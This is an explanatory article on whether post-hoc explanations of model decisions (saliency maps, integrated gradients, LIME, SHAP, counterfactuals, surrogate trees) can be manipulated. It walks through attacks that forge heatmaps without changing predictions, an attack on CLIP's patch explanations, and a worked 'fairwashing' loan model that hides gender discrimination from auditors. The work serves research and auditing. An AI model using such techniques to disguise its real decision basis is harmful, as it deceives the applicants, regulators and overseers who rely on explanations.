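# Whether post-hoc explanations of AI decisions can be manipulated, and how to make them robust

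## What is a post-hoc explanation, and who could tamper with it?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after the decision. Machine-learning models now help people decide on loans, bail and medical diagnoses, and many of the accurate ones are too complicated for anyone to follow. Even the toy neural network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which predicts law students' grades from three facts about each student, has 941 adjustable weights. A post-hoc method doesn't change the model, so it can explain models already in use. But the explanation is separate from the model's calculation, so it can describe that calculation inaccurately.

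Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year. The refusal letter might tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan (the figures come from Wachter and colleagues). This is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. The loan officer might see a bar chart of how much each fact in the file, such as the low income or existing debts, raised the predicted risk of default. This is a feature attribution, which gives one number for each input feature. A regulator, who is more interested in the bank's whole loan book than in one applicant, might receive a surrogate model, here a small decision tree that agrees with the real model in nearly every case. All three explanations could be accurate even though they look very different. The bank produces all of them, and each is separate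 from the model that made the decision.

### How the methods compute an explanation

A model $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$, such as the predicted risk of default. If $f$ were linear, its weights would explain the output. A deep network is far from linear overall, but it is usually almost linear very close to a given input, so its gradient (its slope) there can be used in place of the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. They took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels, and drew the result as a heatmap over the picture, now known as a saliency map. Computing the derivatives takes a single backward pass through the network.

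The trouble with a slope is that it describes only the spot where the input sits. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit at all, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral starting point $x'$, the baseline (a black image, for instance), and adds up the slopes along the straight line from there to the input:

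$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(p(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to this change, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

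Grad-CAM is a related but coarser method for convolutional networks, the image models whose layers hold grids of activations called feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer and average it over all positions to get one weight per map. They then sum the maps using these weights and set negative values to zero. On two standard networks the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which they stretch over the picture. The grid shows roughly where the evidence for "cat" lies, but little about what in that region mattered.

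All of these need access to the network's internals. LIME needs only the model's answers. To explain one decision, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make thousands of altered copies of the input by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They put each copy through the model and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the answers, with nearby copies counting for more:

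$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original it keeps, and $D$ is a distance. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short, in practice by capping the number of features. The fitted weights of $g$ are the explanation. Someone must choose the width $\sigma$, which sets the size of the neighborhood around the original that the explanation covers.

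*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features. In a simplified version of the refused applicant's case, the model uses only income and debt. Without either feature, it predicts a default risk of 0.3, the figure for a typical applicant. It predicts 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with debt alone, and 0.8 with both. The explanation has to divide the increase of 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8, between the two features.

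| Order in which the features arrive | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A low income is worse news about somebody already in debt, so its contribution depends on when it arrives, and the Shapley value settles the matter by averaging over the orders. Income gets 0.3 and debt 0.2, which together make the 0.5. For a set $F$ of features the same average is

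$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when the model knows only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this one satisfies three conditions. The numbers must sum to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that a LIME-style regression recovers the same values if it weights the altered copies in one particular way, and called that version Kernel SHAP. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice most implementations sample.

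The theorem does not specify $v$, and the choice matters a great deal. A credit model cannot run with the debt field empty, so the usual implementation fills in debts from other people's records and averages the results. This treats debt as unrelated to income, and some of the resulting applicants could not exist. They lie off the data manifold, the small region of possible inputs where real data are found, and training did not determine how the model should behave there. LIME's deletions can also produce inputs off the manifold, and attackers have exploited this problem.

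A counterfactual comes from a search. Wachter and colleagues look for an input $x'$ (now the changed version, not a baseline) that reaches the desired output $y'$ while staying close to the original:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

In practice they raise $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Their preferred distance $d$ adds up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to change only a few features. With a plain squared distance instead, their search on the law-school data gave the race variable, which is coded 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They also point out that essentially the same computation produces adversarial examples, the tiny alterations that make an image classifier mistake one object for another.

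They warn that a counterfactual reveals only some of the factors a decision depends on. If the nearest counterfactual for the refused loan changes the applicant's race, then the decision depended on race. If it changes only income, the decision may still have depended on race, so the bank could be discriminating even if its letter about £45,000 is true. In their law-school network, the counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white students.

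Surrogates explain the whole model. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate new inputs, label them with the black box's answers, and train a decision tree on the results. For a model predicting diabetes risk from 384 features, they built trees of 31 nodes. The standard measure of success is fidelity, or how often the tree and the model agree on held-out cases. Because fidelity is an average, a tree can score well and still disagree with the model on every case in a small group of people.

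### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

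Real examples exist in both directions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, draws crisp outlines of the object in a picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recounts a test in which researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and got maps that looked much the same. The maps were plausible, but they can't have had much to do with what the network had learned. In the reverse case, Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME explained one of its decisions by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The classifier really did rely on such words, even though the explanation looks broken. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

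Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation would be false. An adversary who forges an explanation therefore only has to convince the people who look at it.

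Stability, the third property, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The usual formal version is a Lipschitz condition. If $\phi(a)$ is the explanation of input $a$, the ratio $\|\phi(a) - \phi(b)\| / \|a - b\|$ must be at most some fixed number $L$ for any two different inputs $a$ and $b$. The explanation can then change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. A stable explanation can still misdescribe the model. A bank that told every refused applicant "your income" would have perfectly stable explanations, whatever its model did.

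It is less clear whether a faithful explanation must also be stable. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without endorsing, a working assumption in the literature that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations, and that a method which breaks this rule is unfaithful. But suppose a bank scores people by the lower of two marks, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$. For marks of 1.00 and 1.01 the gradient gives all the credit to the first, and for 1.01 and 1.00 all of it to the second. The applicants are nearly identical and their scores are equal, yet both explanations describe the local slope exactly, because the model's slope changes abruptly where the two marks are equal. Instability is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but it doesn't prove the explanation false. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop judging faithfulness as yes or no. An explanation simplifies,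 so a determined critic can always find some input where it fails. They would ask instead whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Where an adversary can act

Let $g(f, x)$ be the explanation of model $f$'s decision on input $x$. The basic attack, in the notation of Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, replaces $x$ with a slightly different $x'$ such that

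$$f(x') \approx f(x) \quad\text{while}\quad g(f, x') \neq g(f, x)$$

An adversary can change the explanation of a decision without changing the decision itself. One way is to tamper with the model, replacing $f$ with an $f'$ that makes about the same predictions across the data but produces different explanations. *SoK*, a survey of such attacks by Noppel and Wressnegger, calls these attacks prediction-preserving. It also describes attacks that change the decision while keeping the explanation looking normal, and dual attacks that change both.

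Noppel and Wressnegger sort adversaries by what they can reach. Those with the least access can change only the input. They submit the image, file or application, and their alteration normally has to be too small to notice or confined to one area. A likely motive is concealment. If an attacker fools a classifier with a doctored patch, a heatmap that highlights the patch could reveal the attack to an analyst, so the attacker shapes the patch to keep its own relevance low. A loan applicant has less to gain, since changing only the explanation doesn't get them the loan.

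A more powerful adversary controls the model itself and can adjust the weights of an existing one or build a new one from scratch. This adversary could be the developer, a supplier or a contractor who does the training. The manipulated model has to pass ordinary testing, so it must be about as accurate as an untampered one or, more strictly, give the same answers as the original on nearly every input. A developer might want to make a biased model look fair to an auditor, while a contractor might want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

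At the top level, the adversary is the operator of the whole system, which is the bank in the running example. The bank can leave the deciding model unchanged, generate explanations from a second, unbiased model, and attach them to the first model's decisions. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that the predictions then match the original model's perfectly, because the original model still produces them. Testing the decisions alone therefore could not reveal the manipulation.

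Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks a little differently, listing ten patterns according to whether the adversary changes the data, the model or the explanation itself. Their list includes an easily overlooked target, the background records that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. The bank picks those records, so tampering with them fits best at the system level in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme.

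The attacker who manipulates an explanation is often the system's operator, whom computer security usually treats as the victim of an outsider. At the upper two levels, the party with access is frequently the one whose conduct is under examination, and it would be deceiving the applicant, the regulator and perhaps its own loan officers.

### Instability with nobody to blame

Explanations can also change without an adversary, so a change alone doesn't prove tampering. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can rank the features differently. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the distance weighting made the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too large to overlook. Surrogates vary too. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, using 2,000 samples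 for each split, an average of only 52% of corresponding nodes matched between one tree and another. With ten times as many samples, 67% matched.

Other differences come from the choice of method or baseline rather than from noise. For the model that returns the weaker of two marks, with marks of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives the first mark all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study of six attribution methods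 on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Random noise in an explanation shrinks with more samples, and over many runs it is as likely to move race up the ranking of features as down. Manipulation shifts the result in a direction somebody chose, so repeating the computation won't average it away. It is hard to identify when it consists of choosing among legitimate methods, baselines and background data. For example, a bank could try several baselines and publish the result in which a sensitive feature looked smallest. The calculation would be correct, and an outsider who saw only that calculation could not tell whether the bank had selected the baseline for that reason or simply used a default.

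Even developers can be unsure whether they are manipulating a model's explanations. Some add a term to the training objective that rewards the model for explanations an expert approves of, such as heatmaps that highlight the object rather than the background. They hope the model will stop relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles deliberate model manipulation, and they leave open whether such a model has learned to rely on better features or its developers have accidentally forged its explanations.

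## Can a small change to the input change the explanation?

When a neural network classifies an image, a change too faint to notice can move the region highlighted by the explanation without changing the predicted label. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a medical example. A doctor whose software calls a pathology image malignant will look at the area the heatmap highlights. A second image that looks the same to the doctor could get the same diagnosis but a heatmap that highlights different tissue.

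### Scrambling the map

Write $g$ for the network and $h(x)$ for its explanation of an image $x$. Ghorbani and colleagues look for the perturbation $\delta$ that changes the explanation most:

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x)$$

The first constraint stops any pixel value from changing by more than $\varepsilon$. The function $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and each of two attacks uses its own version of it. The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the pixels that originally mattered most. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, because viewers often look there.

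At each step of the search, the attacker computes how $D$ responds to every pixel, moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises $D$, and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. These steps do nothing to preserve the label, so after 300 of them the attacker discards every image along the way whose label changed and picks the one with the largest $D$ from the rest.

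Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 512 correctly classified photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, using a small pretrained network called SqueezeNet. They attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. Random noise alone changed the maps considerably. When every pixel was moved up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with any of the three methods. The two attacks were far more effective than noise and changed the maps significantly even at $\varepsilon = 2$, though integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

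The 30% figure overstates how much noise changes the map to a viewer, because noise mostly reshuffled pixels locally and kept the map's overall shape. The shift in the map's centre of mass matched people's impression of change better, and the mass-centre attack caused a much larger shift than noise did. A targeted version of the attack could also move the map's focus to a chosen object. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the focus to a cloud above the truck while the network's prediction stayed "trailer truck".

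Explanations made of training examples were also fragile. Influence functions estimate which training images contributed most to a decision. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five after a perturbation of 8. The network classified one altered sunflower with even higher confidence than the original, but the explanation now consisted of pink and red roses.

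### Choosing the map in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the network produce whatever map they wanted. In their opening example, the heatmap of an ordinary-looking photograph spells out the words "this explanation was manipulated". Their method takes an image $x$, say of a dog, and a target map $h_t$, say the explanation of a cat photograph. It then searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

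$$\|h(x') - h_t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the dog's explanation closer to the cat's. The second penalizes changes to the network's output. This is stricter than keeping the label the same, because the output includes a probability for every class. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search adjusts the pixels by gradient descent and clamps their values after each step to keep the image valid.

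With a ReLU network, this search gets stuck immediately. If the explanation is the gradient, then $h$ is already a first derivative of $g$, so descending on the first term requires a second derivative. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the slope within each piece is constant, so the second derivative there is zero. Sarpong and Commey describe the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. The forged map may lie just across the nearest crease, but the optimiser has no gradient to follow towards it.

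Dombrowski and colleagues therefore search on a slightly different network, in which they replace every ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

For large $\beta$ this is almost the same as a ReLU, but it bends gradually instead of at a corner, so it has a usable second derivative. For most methods they raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. They then ran the finished image through the original ReLU network, so their results apply to that network and not just the substitute.

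They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image network, with 100 randomly chosen images for each method. The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The forged maps closely resembled their targets in every case. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was of the order of 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

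Completeness does not protect integrated gradients from manipulation, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions. If a change to the input barely affects the output, it barely affects that sum, but an attacker can still shift attribution from some pixels to others.

### Why a short step turns the explanation

The images that the network gives the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour. An attacker who wants to change the explanation but keep the score has to move along the surface. The explanation is the direction of the gradient, so a small move can change it a lot if the surface bends sharply.

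A circle shows how much the bending matters. Someone who walks 0.01 units around a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular by about 0.06 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.01 the same walk turns it by 57 degrees. Curvature is one divided by the radius, and the turn, in radians, is the curvature times the distance walked. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a version of this for softplus networks:

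$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs with the same output, and $d$ is the distance between them along the surface. The gradient scaled to length one is $h$, so only its direction matters. The sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood is $\lambda_{\max}$, and the constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires the gradient's length to stay at or above some positive minimum in that neighbourhood, because a vanishing gradient has no stable direction.

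The first inequality comes from adding up the turning along the shortest path from one input to the other. The second holds because $\beta$ controls how sharply each softplus can bend. The explanation can change a lot either because the surface curves tightly or because it folds, so that two images that are close in a straight line are far apart along the surface.

Suppose the bank scores applicants by the lower of two marks. The contour for a score of 1.00 is then L-shaped, with a corner where both marks are 1.00. Applicants with marks of (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) are on either side of it, so the gradient credits a different mark for each of them. The score equals $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off the corner, more so for smaller $\beta$. With $\beta = 1000$, the first mark's share of the credit still drops from over 99.9% to under 0.1% between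 the two applicants. With $\beta = 100$ it drops from 73% to 27%, and with $\beta = 1$ only from 50.2% to 49.8%. This is why Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing as a remedy.

The bound gives no guarantee for an actual ReLU network, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. It is also only an upper limit, so sharp curvature allows a large change in the explanation but does not prove that an attacker can find one. The experiments showed that attackers could. The theorem covers only the gradient method.

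Ghorbani and colleagues give a second reason for the fragility, which is the sheer number of pixels. They consider a single neuron $S = q(w\cdot x)$ with a curved response $q$. If an attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in each feature's importance is

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one with equal entries, that sum is 10 with 100 inputs and 100 with 10,000 inputs, so many invisible shifts add up to a large one. The example is limited, because every feature's importance changes by the same factor and the ranking stays put. Reordering the features takes a network with more than one neuron. Still, the prediction about size agrees with their second dataset. The thumbnail images of CIFAR-10, which have far fewer pixels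 than ImageNet photographs, were harder to attack.

In the single neuron, the input change that disturbs the explanation most also disturbs the prediction most, so an attack on the explanation would be hard to hide. In deeper networks, the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be orthogonal. An attacker can then change the explanation substantially with little effect on the output.

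### Attacks with less access, and other kinds of model

Both of these attacks need access to the network's internals and take hundreds of steps. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack meant to avoid both. The attacker sees only predictions and explanations, and alters the image in a single step. Suppose the network's top prediction for a photograph is "dog" and its second is "cat". The attacker finds the picture that the network most confidently classifies as a cat and gets its explanation. The attacker then takes the most important pixels of the cat picture and blends them faintly into the same positions in the dog picture.

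They compared it with random noise on two networks, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. The table gives the change in the explanation as a percentage of the original map's total, with a blending weight of 6% and the top tenth of the positive features. DeepLIFT SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT's results over several reference images.

| Explanation method | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
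|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 61.3% | 52.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 57.5% | 54.2% | 62.4% | 25.1% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 109.3% | 56.3% |

At these settings the network's confidence in its original answer moved by 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average. The attack changes the map clearly more than noise does on the transformer, but barely more on ResNet-18. With fewer pixels on ResNet-18, noise changes it more than the attack does. For integrated gradients at a 3% blend and the top 1% of features, noise changed the map by 17.5% and the attack by 14.0%. Pesce and colleagues have shown that an attacker with little access can disturb an explanation, but noise alone would have caused much of the disturbance on ResNet-18. Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues' method, their attack also doesn't let the attacker choose the resulting map.

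*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes an attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns the whole image and each candidate caption into lists of numbers, then picks the caption whose list is closest to the image's. A common way to explain its choice is to highlight the patches of the image that best match the caption. The attack, X-Shift, makes selected patches match a caption the attacker chooses, such as "ground", more closely, while keeping CLIP's answer for the whole image as "bench". The paper calls the attack grey-box, but it uses the model's gradients, which anyone can compute because CLIP's weights are public.

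Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the top patches before and after the X-Shift attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and from 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. These are moderate shifts, since an overlap of 0.45 leaves about 62% of the original top patches in place and one of 0.87 leaves about 93%. X-Shift did not change the label when they compared it with ordinary attacks that did. This is better evidence that X-Shift left the prediction alone than the small changes in caption probabilities, which were at most 0.004. Some of the ordinary attacks flipped the label without moving any probability by more than 0.0014. Their test of the attack's components is puzzling, because the version without the main explanation-shifting term produced the lowest overlap, and so the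 largest shift, although they describe it as barely altering the map.

Security software relies on explanations too, since analysts use SHAP values to decide which alerts to pursue. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how these values drift on four datasets of phishing pages and network traffic. They studied two models built from decision trees: random forests, which average many trees, and XGBoost, which adds up small corrections from one tree after another. Their attacks tried to change the decision, so any drift in the explanation was a side effect. With $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ for the average drift when each feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$, they define a stability index:

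$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159 and random forests between 0.140 and 0.287. The formula divides by each model's own maximum drift, so a model whose drift grows in a straight line scores 0.5 however large the drift is. The low scores therefore mean that most of the drift had already happened at very small alterations, but they don't measure its size. The ranking of the two models is also unreliable. It held in all five repetitions on one dataset but in only three of five on another, and it reversed on a third under a stronger attack.

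On the phishing data, an attack called ZOO shifted XGBoost's SHAP values but barely changed its accuracy, which averaged 0.980 under attack and 0.981 without it. An analyst who monitored only the decisions would have seen almost nothing wrong. ZOO estimates a model's slope by making small changes to the input and measuring the output. XGBoost's output is flat almost everywhere, so the estimates were near zero and the attack amounted to random noise. XGBoost was not robust, however, since an attack that needs no slope cut its average accuracy to 0.362. Rajhans and Khawarey let every feature vary independently, so some of their altered records describe traffic that no real network could produce.

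### Is the explanation wrong, or is the model fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute these results to a fault in the network and explicitly reject the conclusion that the explanation methods are broken. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. The attack changes the input, and the network's sensitivity is different at the new input, so the maps from before and after the attack are both correct.

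Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that if a model reasoned differently about two similar inputs, a faithful explanation ought to change, even if the label doesn't. Researchers often discredit an attribution method by finding two similar inputs with the same label and different attributions. One such attack on text, ExplainFooler, changed fewer than 10% of the words on average and cut the rank correlation between explanations by over 20%. The paper introducing it concluded that LIME and integrated gradients were fragile. But a shared label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning was the same, since on a two-class task even random reasoning gives the same label half the time. In another experiment, Ju and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice reading comprehension and then deleted the questions, and it still gave the same answer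 as before in 64% of cases.

The point about labels applies less to Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept all the class probabilities almost fixed. Random reasoning would not reproduce those probabilities. But the plain gradient doesn't require guessing at the model's reasoning, because the slope is a definite quantity. The forged map is the true slope at the altered image, so a method that still returned the original map there would give the wrong slope.

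A gradient can be correct and still be useless to the person reading it, because it predicts the effect of a change only over the range where the model's output is roughly linear. If the gradient changes direction within an alteration too small to see, it can't predict what would happen if someone covered the dog's head, which is closer to what most people want from a heatmap. So part of the fault lies with whoever presents the gradient at a single point as an explanation of what mattered in the picture.

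Other methods are harder to defend in this way. Guided backpropagation produces much the same map even for a network with random weights, so a change in its map is poor evidence of a change in the model's reasoning. With CLIP, the label comes from the numbers for the whole image, while the heatmap comes from the numbers for its patches. X-Shift changes the patch numbers while keeping the whole-image answer the same. The heatmap can therefore change without any change in how the model reached its label, which suggests that the heatmap never closely reflected the decision.

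One way to test an explanation is to remove the features it highlights and see whether the model's output drops. Ju and colleagues found that the result depends on how the experimenter removes them. They compared three attribution methods on a model that classifies film reviews. One method scored best when they deleted words, another when they substituted plausible alternatives, and the third when they overwrote the unimportant words with a blank token. None of these ways of removing words is obviously the right one.

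If the network is fragile, its developers can retrain it, but if the explanation method is at fault, they can compute the explanation differently and leave the network unchanged. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that defences aimed only at stability keep the explanation steady under attack without guaranteeing that the model uses the right features. For example, a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them could pass every stability test if its heatmap kept highlighting the water.

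## Can a model be built to give innocent explanations?

A developer who controls a model can build it so that its decisions discriminate while its explanations look innocent for every applicant, without changing anyone's input. Accuracy tests won't reveal this, because the developer can keep the model's answers on real records almost or exactly the same.

### What training leaves open

Training leaves a model's behaviour largely unconstrained off the data manifold, where inputs combine in ways that don't occur in the data. Suppose everyone in a bank's files pays exactly 40% of their income in tax. No record then shows how the model should treat someone with a high income and no tax bill, so two models can agree on every customer and disagree widely about that imaginary person. Many explanation methods depend on how the model treats such people. The gradient with respect to income measures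 the effect of raising income while tax stays fixed, and LIME and SHAP also use mismatched incomes and tax bills. A developer can therefore manipulate the explanation by changing how the model treats imaginary people, without changing its decisions about real customers.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how a bank could do this with a very simple loan model. (Fairwashing means using explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair.) The model sees gender, coded 1 for men and −1 for women, and income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its score is

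$$0.9\cdot\text{gender} + 0.1\cdot\text{income}$$

and a positive score means a loan. Income can add at most 0.1, so every man gets a loan and the bank refuses every woman. The gradient exposes this at once, since gender has 90% of the total weight.

Now the bank adds a third feature, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It also adds the term 1000 · (0.4 · income − tax) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant. Multiplied out, the new score is

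$$0.9\cdot\text{gender} + 400.1\cdot\text{income} - 1000\cdot\text{tax}$$

The table shows this for a man and a woman who each have an income of 0.5 and therefore paid 0.2 in tax. Each entry is the feature's weight times its value.

| Applicant and model | Gender | Income | Tax | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, original | 0.9 | 0.05 | none | 0.95 |
| Man, altered | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.95 |
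| Woman, original | −0.9 | 0.05 | none | −0.85 |
| Woman, altered | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | −0.85 |

The decisions are identical, but gender's share of the gradient has fallen from 90% to 0.06%. Anyone reading the explanation would conclude that the bank decides on income and tax. The usual implementation of SHAP would also give a misleading explanation. For a weighted sum, it scores each feature by multiplying its weight by its distance from the average, and the weights on income and tax are now very large.

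The bank needs no special access for this, because it chooses its own features and weights. But small errors in the tax data can break the trick. If a man's recorded tax is above the 40% rule by a thousandth of the highest income, his score falls by 1, from 0.95 to −0.05, and he loses his loan. Real tax bills include allowances and rounding, so a multiplier of 1000 would make the scores unreliable. With a multiplier of 10, errors could be a hundred times larger before they had the same effect, and gender would still have only 6% of the weight. An attentive reader might also wonder why two huge contributions almost cancel. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, and they ran the published version on synthetic applicants because the licences of their two real credit datasets did not allow them to publish the results.

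### The general theorem

The same freedom exists for complicated models. Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions inside the space of all possible inputs, which has $D$ dimensions. Take any classifier $g$ whose slopes stay within some limit, and any target explanation $h^t$. They prove that another classifier $\tilde g$ exists such that, for every $x$ on $S$,

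$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g,i}(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

Here $h_{\tilde g}$ is the explanation of the new classifier. The new classifier gives the same answers as the old one on all real data, so it has the same test error, but its explanation is close to whatever the developer wanted.

For the gradient, Anders and colleagues split the directions at a data point into $d$ that run along the surface and $D-d$ that lead off it. Along the surface, the two classifiers must have the same slopes because they have the same values there. Off the surface, nothing constrains the new classifier, and Anders and colleagues show that a smooth function exists whose slopes in those directions equal the target. They scale both explanations so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The squared error is then at most 1 in each of the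 $d$ constrained directions and zero in the others, so the mean squared error is at most $d/D$.

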